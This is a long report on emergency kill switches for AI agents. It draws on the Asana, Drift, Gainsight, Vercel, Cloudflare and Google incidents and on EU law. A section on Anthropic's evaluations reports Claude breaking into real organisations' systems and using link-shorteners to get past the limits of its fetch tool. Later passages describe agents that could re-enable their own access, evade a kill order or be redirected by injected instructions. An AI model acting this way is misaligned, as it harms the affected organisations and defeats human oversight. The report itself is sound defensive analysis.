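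The system also must not combine parts of different approvals. Suppose one manager approved a payment of €2,000, and that approval still stands. The amount then rose to €3,000, and a second manager approved the new amount but later withdrew that approval. A program that checks separately for an approval that still stands and an approval of the current amount would find both, although nobody now approves paying €3,000. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires one complete, valid approval for the exact change. If one such approval lapses but another exists, the work goes ahead.

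A switch that turns off all agents is simpler in this respect, because no payment can go ahead on another agent's permission. But the same queue may hold payments that the bookkeeper entered by hand, and those should still go out. The product can tell the two kinds apart only if it records who or what created each job.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with trading programs. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every trading venue it is connected to. An unexecuted order resembles one of the 20 queued payments because the firm has sent it but nobody has traded on it yet. A switch that only blocked new orders would not satisfy this rule, just as refusing new calls doesn't stop the payment queue.

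The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. It can then cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the others in place. In the accounting product, each queued payment would need a label identifying the user, the agent and the connection it came from.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether a firm had to link its systems so that a single button could cancel all its orders. ESMA (2017) stressed in reply that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected.

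A companion rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (copy published by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator), requires trading venues to have a kill function too. One of its uses is to cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request when the firm cannot cancel them itself for technical reasons. The wholesaler would benefit from a similar arrangement with its bank, in case the accounting product stops responding while payments are waiting at the bank.

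Under the companion rule, a venue can cancel completed trades if certain of its own systems malfunction, but this is separate from the kill function. An accounting product should probably also keep the two separate, because trying to reverse the 24 completed payments automatically could also take money back from suppliers whose bank details were correct.

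## Cases where access was cut off for everyone

### Asana closes its MCP server

Asana, which makes project management software, had a fault almost exactly like the earlier example of one tenant's agents reading another tenant's invoices. The company released an MCP server as an optional feature on May 1, 2025, and on June 4 found a bug that could show the server's users other companies' information. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, there was no outside attack, and the bug could reveal only certain kinds of records, such as projects, teams and tasks. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) also lists comments and uploaded files, and gives Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected.

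Asana took the whole server offline about a day after the discovery. UpGuard implies this happened on June 4, while SANS's *NewsBites* and Lyons, who covered the case for *The Register*, give June 5. The server stayed off until June 17, so agents lost access for about 12 days, even at companies whose data had not leaked. As in the invoice example, switches for single tenants would not have been enough.

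Asana reset every connection before restoring access, so users had to reconnect manually. If no tokens had leaked, blocking access temporarily might have been enough. But an old connection could also have held a link to the wrong tenant, which would have made a reset safer. Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Lyons notes, so outsiders can't tell whether the reset was necessary.

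### Drift: five cut-offs in 16 days

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connect to Salesforce and other software. Its maker, Salesloft, had the same role as the maker of the bookkeeper's assistant, and Salesforce had the same role as the accounting vendor. Thieves who steal tokens from an assistant's maker can reach the data of every company that uses the assistant. The accounting vendor can then cut off that assistant for all 500 tenants and leave other assistants connected.

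According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which includes the company's notices and a summary of the investigation by the security company Mandiant, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. From August 8 to 18, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft detected a problem on August 20, a date IT Brew (2025) confirms, and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce the same day.

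This first step was too narrow. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. A week later it said that all Drift integrations could be affected, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). Other companies then closed more connections, and finally Salesloft took Drift itself offline:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
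| August 20 | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift's existing connections to Salesforce, though customers could reconnect at once |
| By August 28 | Google | Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| By August 31 | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot |
| By August 31 | Salesforce | All connections between Salesloft's other products and Salesforce |
| September 5, 6 a.m. Eastern Time | Salesloft | Drift itself |

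Google acted because someone had also misused tokens from Drift's email application, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* explains.

Salesloft may also have asked customers to reconnect too early. In Mandiant's timeline, the intrusion lasted until September 5, so customers who followed the August 20 instructions gave Drift new tokens before Salesloft had finished securing the token store. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity, and it did not mention any theft of the new tokens in its notices. Still, it would have been safer to secure the store before asking customers to reconnect.

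Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself, but it could not cancel the API keys that some customers had created in other companies' products. Each of those customers had to find the integration in Drift's settings, then revoke the key in the other product. If a customer overlooked the notice, its key stayed valid even after Drift went offline.

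The fourth cut-off in the table affected people who had no connection to Drift. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity in it. Salespeople could still make calls and book meetings, but the product no longer logged their activities in Salesforce or imported new records from it.

Salesloft's own AI agents kept running during this time, using data from the last synchronisation. This is convenient for a few hours, but the data soon goes out of date. An agent could describe a deal as open a week after the customer had signed. In the accounting example, an assistant that has lost access to payment records but can still send email might send payment reminders to customers who have paid since the cut-off. If an agent can keep working from an old copy of the data, it should at least show the copy's date.

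Drift came back on September 16, after 11 days offline, and Salesloft restored its missing integrations one at a time. Salesloft's main product also regained its connection to Salesforce. Data in the two systems had changed separately while they were disconnected, so Salesloft's staff contacted each customer to reconcile it before turning synchronisation back on.

While Drift was still closed to customers, Salesloft warned them that systems it was about to turn on for security tests might send automatic notifications, and told them to ignore these. Staff who have just heard about a theft could easily mistake such a notification for an attack, or ignore a real attack because they think it is one of the notifications. A vendor can avoid this confusion by turning off outgoing messages before it restarts anything else.

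### Gainsight: all tokens revoked on the day of the warning

Three months later, Salesforce faced a similar problem with Gainsight, whose software helps companies look after existing customers. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, writes that on November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about requests that used tokens issued to Gainsight's connector but came from addresses outside Gainsight's systems. AppOmni's *Security Advisory* (2025) reports that Salesforce issued a public advisory at 8 p.m. the same day.

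By then Salesforce had revoked every access and refresh token of Gainsight's applications. It had also removed the applications from AppExchange, its add-on store, during the investigation, according to the advisory quoted in ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*. In the Drift case, customers had been free to reconnect on the first day.

The cut-off again went beyond the known damage. Gainsight said its Staircase product was not affected and that Salesforce had disconnected it only as a precaution, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*. The precaution seems justified in this case, because nobody could yet know how far the breach extended. Salesforce initially gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers and had expanded it by November 21, though Gainsight's chief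 executive said only a handful had had data taken or exposed.

The way Salesforce spotted the theft suggests a narrower control, in which the server accepts a token only from known addresses. Salesloft, too, told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of addresses and that they should treat anything else as suspect. Enforcing such a list would block a stolen token used from elsewhere, and might make it unnecessary to cut off every customer. It would work for an assistant that connects from its maker's machines, but not for one on the bookkeeper's laptop, which may have a different address every day. It also fails if the thief sends requests from inside the maker's own systems.

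### Context.ai: an incomplete first response

In the April 2026 breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, the first company to notice an intruder did not realise that tokens were missing. A Vercel employee used an AI tool from Context.ai and had connected it to a Google Workspace account.

Securonix (2026) gives this sequence of events. In February, a Context.ai employee downloaded Roblox cheating scripts that contained a password-stealing program. In March, Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its cloud systems but did not discover that OAuth tokens had been compromised. On March 27, Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from the Chrome store. On April 19, Vercel announced that someone had entered its internal systems.

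According to Trend Micro, the attackers had used the tokens to take over the Vercel employee's Google account. From there, they reached environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, for a limited number of customers' projects. Vercel's services kept running, according to Auxiliar AI's *Vercel security incident* (2026), so customers kept their access, though some had secrets exposed.

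Neither step in March was enough to disable a stolen token. Blocking an intruder in one cloud account doesn't cancel tokens the intruder has already copied, and removing an extension from a store mainly prevents new installations. If Context.ai had revoked all its users' tokens as soon as it found the intruder, any stolen ones would have stopped working, and users would only have had to sign in again.

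Vercel also found more compromised accounts after its first announcement, Apostol (2026) reported on April 24 in *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*. The first count of affected customers was too low in the Drift, Gainsight and Vercel cases. An operator who cuts off only the customers on the first list will probably have to cut off more a few days later.

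### Anthropic takes its own agents offline

Anthropic's shutdowns in 2026 affected agents in its own tests. On July 23, it began reviewing old records of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude tries to break into practice systems. It stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered three organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test environment belonged to an outside partner and had an internet connection that neither company knew about.

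*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic resumed its evaluations in stages, with internal ones returning after a short pause and external ones returning under new rules. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. One condition for restarting was a program that monitors each run. If Claude tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is in effect an automatic kill switch for one agent, so Anthropic no longer has to stop every run because of a single bad one.

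On October 9, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, some of them on websites of US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own fetch tool. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and their impact minimal.

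Anthropic nevertheless responded more broadly, cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could be sure of controlling its agents, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports. The link-shortening case helps explain why. Limits on a fetch tool work only if someone foresees every way around them, which isn't necessary when the environment has no connection.

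Anthropic could cut off access for everyone more easily than most vendors could, because the people who lost access were its own researchers. If the accounting vendor closed its agent interface without giving a date, 300 companies would have to reorganise their work.

One of the three July incidents gives another reason for a switch to answer with a clear refusal instead of just making the service disappear. A model that could not reach its practice target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It had instructions to break in somewhere and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so a bookkeeper's assistant should behave much better. But agents often look for other ways when a target is offline, which is why Anthropic now asks evaluators to check that every task can be solved.

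### Weeks or months to notice, a day to cut off

The companies in four of these cases acted within about a day of finding the problem. Finding it took much longer:

| Case | Earliest known or possible start | Discovery | Time unnoticed | First cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asana | May 1, when the server opened | June 4 | Up to 34 days | Within about a day |
| Drift | March 22, when the intrusion began (copying of Salesforce data: August 8) | August 20 | About five months (copying: 12 days) | Same day |
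| Gainsight | October 23 | November 19 | Up to 27 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | April | July 23 | About three months | Same day |

The Gainsight start date comes from the *Cybersecurity Alert* by FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, which told firms to check their logs from October 23 onwards. The misuse may have begun later. The bug in Asana's server may likewise have appeared after the server launched.

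In these cases, better monitoring would have prevented far more of the harm than a faster switch. Even a switch that worked in one second instead of one hour would have prevented very little. Speed matters more when someone notices the problem at once, such as when an agent is visibly deleting invoices, because each minute of delay allows more damage.

The dates come from the companies involved, which also decide what counts as "discovery", so an engineer may have suspected a problem days before the official date. Asana's is the only one of these cases in which a vendor closed an MCP server to its customers. The thieves in the Drift and Gainsight cases used ordinary scripts, so those cases are little evidence of how AI agents behave when a vendor cuts them off.

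A bigger limitation is that companies mostly publish such accounts when customers have lost data or service. A vendor that closes its agent interface for ten minutes to fix a bug has little reason to write about it. Cloudflare had used its kill switch "on a number of occasions" to limit incidents before December 2025, but mentioned this only when explaining the time it went wrong. Published cases can therefore show what may go wrong with a switch, but not how often switches work or how long a typical shutdown lasts.

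### Cloudflare's kill switch meets a new kind of rule

Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025, began during the rollout of a fix for a security flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The fix caused errors in an internal testing tool, so engineers turned the tool off with a global kill switch. Parts of Cloudflare's network then began answering requests with error 500. The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles, according to Converge Digest.

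The testing tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Cloudflare explains that the kill switch correctly skipped this action. But a later piece of code, which collected the results of all the rules, was written as if every "execute" rule had a result. This rule had none because it had not run, so the code failed. The mistake had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had ever used the kill switch on an "execute" rule.

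The accounting product could easily contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose the finance director switches off billing, and the server correctly skips "create invoice". A later step, which writes every tool call to the activity log, looks up the new invoice's number and crashes because there is no invoice. If the same program also handles people's requests, the crash could lock out the staff of all 500 tenants, even though the switch was meant only for one company's agents.

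Cloudflare's engineers followed a written procedure when they used the switch, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) emphasises. But the procedure was the same for emergencies and inconveniences. The testing tool they turned off was internal and probably did not have to be off everywhere within a minute. A gradual change would have exposed the error on a few machines first.

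Reversing the change took only about a minute, so most of the 25 minutes must have gone on noticing the errors, finding their cause and deciding what to do. A settings page that shows recent switch changes next to the error rate could shorten that time. So could requiring whoever uses the switch to watch the error rate for five minutes afterwards and reverse the change if the rate jumps.

### Google's red button and missing flag

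Six months earlier, a Google Cloud outage lasted for hours even though the code that failed had an emergency off switch. On May 29, 2025, Google had added that code, a set of new quota checks, to Service Control, the system that decides whether to accept customers' requests. The switch, which Google calls a "red button", could turn off that part of the system, but the code had no protection against faulty data and no feature flag to introduce it gradually.

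Google installed the program region by region, which would normally reveal a serious error, but the faulty code ran only if a policy used the new checks, and for two weeks none did. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison, the policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide.

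The red button could help only after a crash, whereas a flag would have let Google turn on the new checks in one region first. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, considers the lack of a gradual rollout the most embarrassing admission in the report. But a flag alone would not have been enough, because engineers would again have found nothing if they had turned on the checks region by region without adding a policy that used them.

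Smaller regions began to recover when the red button's rollout was complete, about 40 minutes into the outage. Larger ones took longer, and the whole incident lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). The rollout was therefore complete within the first tenth of the outage, and most of the remaining time was spent on recovery.

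Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because Google's system for informing them depended on the cloud that had failed, according to BTW Media. A kill switch could have the same problem, since the operator may not be able to open the settings page if it runs on the servers that the agents are overloading. The switch and the page that informs tenants about it should run on other servers.

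Turning something off by accident can do as much damage. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that on May 19, 2025, a change to the settings of Google's virtual machine service mistakenly disabled a feature flag. For 8 hours and 42 minutes, Google had trouble ending some discounted machines, and customers in two US regions had trouble creating new ones. The failure was narrower than the June outage but lasted over an hour longer. Alerting the people responsible whenever a flag like this changes would make such a mistake easier to find.

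### Rehearsing the switch

The accounting vendor should rehearse using its kill switch, because occasional use, like Cloudflare's, is not the same as a rehearsal. It should switch off each kind of tool in turn: one that reads, one that writes, one that touches two modules, and one that starts a background job. After each test, someone should check that the log, the tool list and the staff's own pages still work, because Cloudflare's failure occurred in a step after the one the switch had skipped.

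The first test should run on a copy of the system with no real customers. A second should run on the live system, for instance on one of its 20 servers at a quiet hour, because a copy rarely has all the settings and old data of the real one. The test also needs data that make the relevant code run. In Google's case, a red button for the new quota checks would have passed any test in which no policy used them.

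Rehearsals should also be timed. In Google's outage, about 15 minutes passed between finding the cause and having the button ready. A vendor that practises twice a year would know how long its own switch takes to get ready and whether the engineer on duty at night has permission to use it. Each rehearsal should continue until agents are working again, because the Drift and Google cases suggest that restoring access can take much longer than cutting it off.

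If nobody has rehearsed a switch, it may be worth trying it on one server for 30 seconds before sending it to the rest. At 200 calls a second across 20 servers, the other 19 would accept about 5,700 more calls in that time. A crash like Cloudflare's that hit every server for 25 minutes would make 300,000 calls fail. If accepted and failed calls did equal harm, the wait would be worth it if the chance of a crash exceeded about 2%. During a data leak, an accepted call may well do ten times as much harm as a failed one, which raises the threshold to 19%. If the switch has passed its rehearsals, the operator can reasonably skip the wait.

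## Who may use the switch, on what grounds, and when to lift it

A working switch is of little use if nobody on duty is allowed to use it. But if many people are, a single stolen account may be enough to stop a business.

### Four possible holders

The vendor, a tenant administrator, the tenant's security team or an automatic rule could each hold a switch. They have different information and make different mistakes:

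| Holder | Best information | Likely blind spot | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's engineers | Faults in the shared code, and errors that appear at many tenants | What each tenant's agents are doing that day | Stopping 300 companies over a problem at one |
| Tenant administrator | The company's own work and deadlines | Faults that start outside the company | Acting too late, or misusing the switch |
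| Tenant's security team | Stolen credentials and odd activity across several products | Which jobs the business can't postpone | Stopping payroll on payday |
| Automatic rule | Whatever it measures, at any hour | The reason for an unusual measurement | False alarms |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), published in November by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a switch. The intervention owner may not be the technology's developer or owner, so anyone ordering a shutdown has to know who it is and how to reach them. The wholesaler's finance director, for example, needs the vendor's emergency phone number in case data leak between tenants, because a support form may not get an answer until the next working day.

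### How many companies can stop an agent in one step

Two in three companies can't switch off their AI agents in one step, according to a November 2026 survey of 214 leaders by the survey platform Gather. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step switch.

Even so, many companies with named owners may lack a one-step switch. If half of the companies surveyed had named owners, a threefold difference would mean that about 50% of the companies with named owners had a one-step switch, compared with 17% of those without.

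The survey shows only a correlation. Naming owners may lead companies to build better switches, or careful companies may do both. Help Net Security, which published Zorz's article, also calls the survey "a NewCore survey" in its summary, and NewCore is a vendor. Its chief executive uses the result to argue that companies should record each agent's owner in the identity provider and refuse credentials to agents without one. The advice seems sensible, since an owner knows what an agent does and whom a shutdown would affect, but NewCore may profit if companies follow it.

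Most of the leaders were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of these confident leaders had found an agent in the past year that their security team hadn't approved or didn't know about. A switch that refuses all agents doesn't need a list, so it can stop unlisted agents that a switch for single agents can't.

### One person to stop, two to restart

MintMCP's kill switch requires a single permission for the organisation's settings, and Aspire lets only "Admin" users disable MCP. Both products then ask the same person to confirm, which guards against accidental clicks but not deliberate misuse.

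Requiring a second person would make misuse harder but slow an emergency stop. If two administrators each have an 80% chance of answering the phone at night, there is a 96% chance that at least one answers but only a 64% chance that both do. During a leak on the accounting platform, where agents make 200 calls a second, waiting five minutes for a second engineer would let 60,000 calls through.

A disgruntled administrator, or an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account, could switch off all the agents an hour before the payroll deadline. The harm depends on how easily someone else can reverse the shutdown. A colleague can lift a block in a minute, but mass revocation forces every user to reconnect, and deleted settings may be permanently lost. It therefore makes sense to let one person block agents but require two people for mass revocation or deletion.

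Turning agents back on should also take two people. An attacker with a stolen agent token may want access restored even more than a disgruntled administrator wants it stopped, and waiting an hour for a second opinion usually does little harm. A company with only one administrator could use the vendor's support staff as the second person, if they verify the administrator's identity without relying on the administrator's account.

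A malicious administrator could also switch agents off and then remove the other administrators so that nobody else can turn the agents back on. The product can guard against this by notifying every administrator whenever someone uses the switch and by delaying the removal of administrators while agents are off.

### Keeping the switch out of agents' reach

An agent must not be able to turn its own access back on. In FluentCRM, an agent with the right WordPress password could do so. *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends keeping the control outside the agent's reasoning, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that one vendor promises its "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but concludes that it won't be easy to build an off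 switch that AI can't defeat.

An agent that controls the finance director's browser could click "Enable" even if the accounting product's settings page and API refuse agents' credentials. Restoring access should therefore require a fresh sign-in with a second device that the agent can't operate, such as a phone.

An agent may also get around the switch by asking a person for help. It could truthfully tell the bookkeeper that reminders are late because agents are off, and the bookkeeper might pass this on as an urgent request to turn them back on. The page for restoring access should show why agents were stopped, so that whoever approves the request knows what was wrong.

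Letting an agent switch other agents off is less dangerous, and a monitoring agent may need to do so. But an attacker could trick the monitoring agent into stopping healthy agents, so it should be able to pause only one agent at a time.

### Manual and automatic triggers

Petronella Tech's *From Table Stakes to Tabletop* distinguishes automated triggers, such as a measurement that crosses a limit, from human ones, such as a customer's complaint. A person can recognize a problem from a complaint like "I paid this invoice last week", while an automatic rule might miss it because the agent's calls look normal. But an automatic rule works even when the engineers are asleep. If an engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and log in, an agent that makes one call a second will make 600 more calls in that time.

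Products offer both kinds. Okta's documented procedure for disabling an agent is manual, while Redpanda's switch can also respond to a policy.

Feldgoise and colleagues note that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Limits are harder to set for an AI agent than for a tank, which is unsafe above a certain pressure. If an agent makes sixty payments in an hour, the cause may be a fault or just the end of the month. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* reports that AI kill switches have no overarching design standard, and advises companies to define each agent's risks first and then choose objective measurements for them.

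The most reliable triggers detect something that should never happen. If one tenant's agent receives another tenant's invoice, a single case is reason enough to stop. Triggers based on unusual behaviour are much less reliable, because it is often harmless.

Suppose a detector checks each agent once a day and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the days when an agent is healthy. Over 10,000 agent-days, it causes 10 needless shutdowns. The accounting platform has 3,600 agents (300 tenants with 12 each), so 10,000 agent-days pass in less than three days. If agents misbehave on two of those agent-days and the detector catches both, only 2 of its 12 alarms are real.

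Whether such a detector is worth using depends on what each alarm stops. An automatic stop pays off if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that the stop prevents, and C is the cost of a needless stop. Here p is 2 ÷ 12, or one in six. Suppose a stop prevents one wrong payment of €2,000, and each agent that stands idle for an hour costs €50 in lost work.

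| What each alarm stops for an hour | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of a needless stop | Worth it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | €333 | €42 | Yes |
| All 3,600 agents | €333 | €150,000 | No |

The same detector is therefore reliable enough for pausing one agent but far too unreliable for shutting down the platform. A suspected leak between tenants is a stronger reason to shut down the platform, because the harm could run into millions and the alarm is much more likely to be real.

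A vendor could reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each is wrong on 0.1% of healthy agent-days and their errors are independent, they cause one needless shutdown per million healthy agent-days. But the errors probably won't be independent, since a busy month-end could set off both detectors. The pair will also miss any problem that either detector misses.

Attackers can trigger an automatic rule on purpose. Someone who knows that a burst of calls stops an agent could send the wholesaler a stream of emails that the assistant has to look up. The rule should therefore normally pause only the agent that triggered it and alert a person, who can decide whether to stop more.

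### Full shutdown or graduated response

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal work, argues for a graduated response. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), Bhakti Pitre, one of its vice presidents, says that a pause and an investigation may be enough if an agent stops producing results. But Pitre says a company has to shut down an agent that is allowed to give discounts of up to 10% and starts giving 100% because an attacker has slipped instructions into the text it reads.

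Pitre adds that whoever makes this decision needs the business context, such as which processes depend on the agent. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that maps those dependencies, but the point is fair. A security team that stops an agent on payday without knowing it prepares the payroll may cause more harm than the agent would have.

The discount example also suggests that some emergencies can be prevented. If the product itself refused any discount above 10%, the attacker could not get 100% off, and the company could investigate the agent with less urgency.

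MintMCP's documentation recommends a different control for each kind of problem:

| Problem | Recommended control | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tool behaves badly | Disable the tool | That tool |
| A connector is stuck or holds an old credential | Restart the connector | That connector, briefly |
| A shared token may have leaked | Replace the token | Anything that still uses the old token |
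| One person should have no access | Suspend the user in the identity provider | That person's access |
| One Virtual MCP needs investigation | Restrict who may use it | Access for everyone outside the permitted group |
| Stolen credentials, runaway activity or an unclear problem that needs a complete stop | Use the kill switch | All gateway traffic in the organisation |

An administrator who wants to block all access to a Virtual MCP, even for other administrators, has to delete it and rebuild it later. MintMCP calls this a last resort. When a token is replaced in an outside secret store, MintMCP may take about five minutes to pick up the new value.

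*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026), a TechRadar opinion piece, rejects kill switches more bluntly in its summary: "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can reach. The published incidents partly support this view, since weeks or months often passed before anyone noticed a problem, and a limit would have worked from the start. But containment also fails, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so companies need both containment and a kill switch.

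The best argument for a blunt switch is that people often don't know the cause when they have to act. Petronella Tech advises companies to put containment before a perfect diagnosis. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, but accept that a broader one may be justified, for example when an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operator noticing. The first lists of affected customers in the Drift, Gainsight and Vercel cases were incomplete, which is another reason to start broadly.

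The finance director can stop only the bookkeeper's assistant for an hour, which costs €50, or all 12 of the wholesaler's agents, which costs €600. The broader stop is worth the extra €550 if there is more than a 27.5% chance that another agent is about to make a wrong €2,000 payment. At 9:05, forged bank details are in the system and nobody knows how they got there, so the chance may well be that high. By 10:00, the finance director may be able to see from the logs that only one assistant read the forged emails, and can then let the other 11 agents resume.

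A good default for one company is therefore to start with a broad stop and narrow it as people learn more. The vendor needs stronger evidence before it stops 300 companies, because a mistake would do much more harm.

### What the law requires

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An agent that handles payments, for example, should not stop between paying a supplier and recording the payment. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no specific time limit for stopping.

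Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes these as the uses listed in Annex III and AI in regulated products under Annex I. Annex III includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. An assistant that sends payment reminders is unlikely to be high-risk. One that uses payroll data to evaluate employees might be, and its provider would then have to design it so that people can stop it. The accounting vendor probably wouldn't have that duty just because the assistant reads data through the vendor's agent interface.

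The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for products under Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

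The European Commission's *Article 26* will also require companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a company has reason to think that a system presents a risk as the law defines it, it will have to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. An overseer who needs approval from several managers to stop a system would probably lack the necessary authority.

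A passage in the Act's introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for systems to have, where appropriate, built-in limits that they cannot override. With some exceptions, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but it does not require two people to stop a system. The second person checks the risky action, as in the proposal above to require two people for turning agents back on.

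In the United States, members of Congress introduced several bills between July and September 2026, including an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Emergency Button Act. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes them as part of a push to control the companies that develop the most advanced models. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. The summary of *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what would stop and when this would be justified. An order against a model's developer could stop the bookkeeper's assistant even though the accounting product was working normally, so the wholesaler needs a way to send reminders by hand.

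General company law may require a switch sooner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. Blycha and colleagues reason that agents have already taken unauthorised, irreversible actions in public incidents, so a director should foresee such harm even if nobody could predict the exact mistake. They extend this to agents that staff use without approval, which the confident leaders in Gather's survey often discovered. This is an argument from existing court decisions, not a ruling about kill switches, and they use it to promote a legal and technical system they designed.

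### Notices and logs

When an Aspire customer disables MCP, users whose assistants try to connect get a message that business data is unavailable because MCP is off for the organisation. Users can then see that the stop was deliberate and don't waste time trying to reconnect. A good notice would also give a contact, the time of the next update and a way to do urgent work by hand.

Users don't need to know who used the switch. Aspire shows its banner, with that person's name and the date, only to administrators. This seems right, because other administrators can ask the person what happened, while employees whose work has stopped can't pressure that person to reverse it. The notice to users should not describe the fault in detail either, in case an attacker reads it.

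The audit log has to stay on while agents are off, because that is when investigators need it most. MintMCP records who used the kill switch and the setting before and after. When someone changes a credential, it records the change but not the credential itself. It can also send these events to the customer's security monitoring system. That copy is especially useful if an administrator misuses the switch, since the administrator may not be able to alter it.

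A log entry could also include the reason for the stop. An administrator who reads "forged bank details in supplier payments, cause unknown" knows what to check before lifting the block, which they couldn't learn from "Off at 9:05 by the finance director" alone. The reason should be optional when switching off, so that nobody loses time typing, and compulsory when switching back on.

Article 26 will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is a sensible minimum for other agents too, because the intrusion in the Drift case went unnoticed for about five.

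### Bringing agents back

An emergency stop shouldn't end by itself. If it expired after four hours and the repair took five, agents would return to a broken system, and an attacker could wait for the stop to expire. Aspire keeps MCP off until an administrator turns it on. But people may forget that a stop is in place, so the product should remind a named person every few hours to decide whether it is still necessary.

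Before lifting the stop, someone should try to reproduce the problem and confirm that they can't. After a leak between tenants, for example, a test agent at one test company should try to read another test company's invoice. The administrator should also check the queue for old jobs and find out whether existing connections will come back, which varies by product.

Restoring access should not undo narrower decisions. When an Aspire administrator turns MCP back on, each tool's earlier settings return, and anyone who was individually blocked stays blocked.

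MintMCP's switch restores all traffic at once, which is convenient after a false alarm. After a real fault, restoring access in stages is safer. The accounting vendor could start with 3 of its 300 tenants, then move to 30, then to all of them. If tenants make equal numbers of calls, the first stage produces 7,200 calls an hour.

An hour without errors at this stage proves less than it seems to. If n independent calls produce no fault, the true fault rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For each stage, this gives the number of faults that could remain:

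| Tenants with access | Calls in one hour, all without a fault | Faults per hour still possible with all 300 tenants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7,200 | Up to 300 |
| 30 | 72,000 | Up to 30 |
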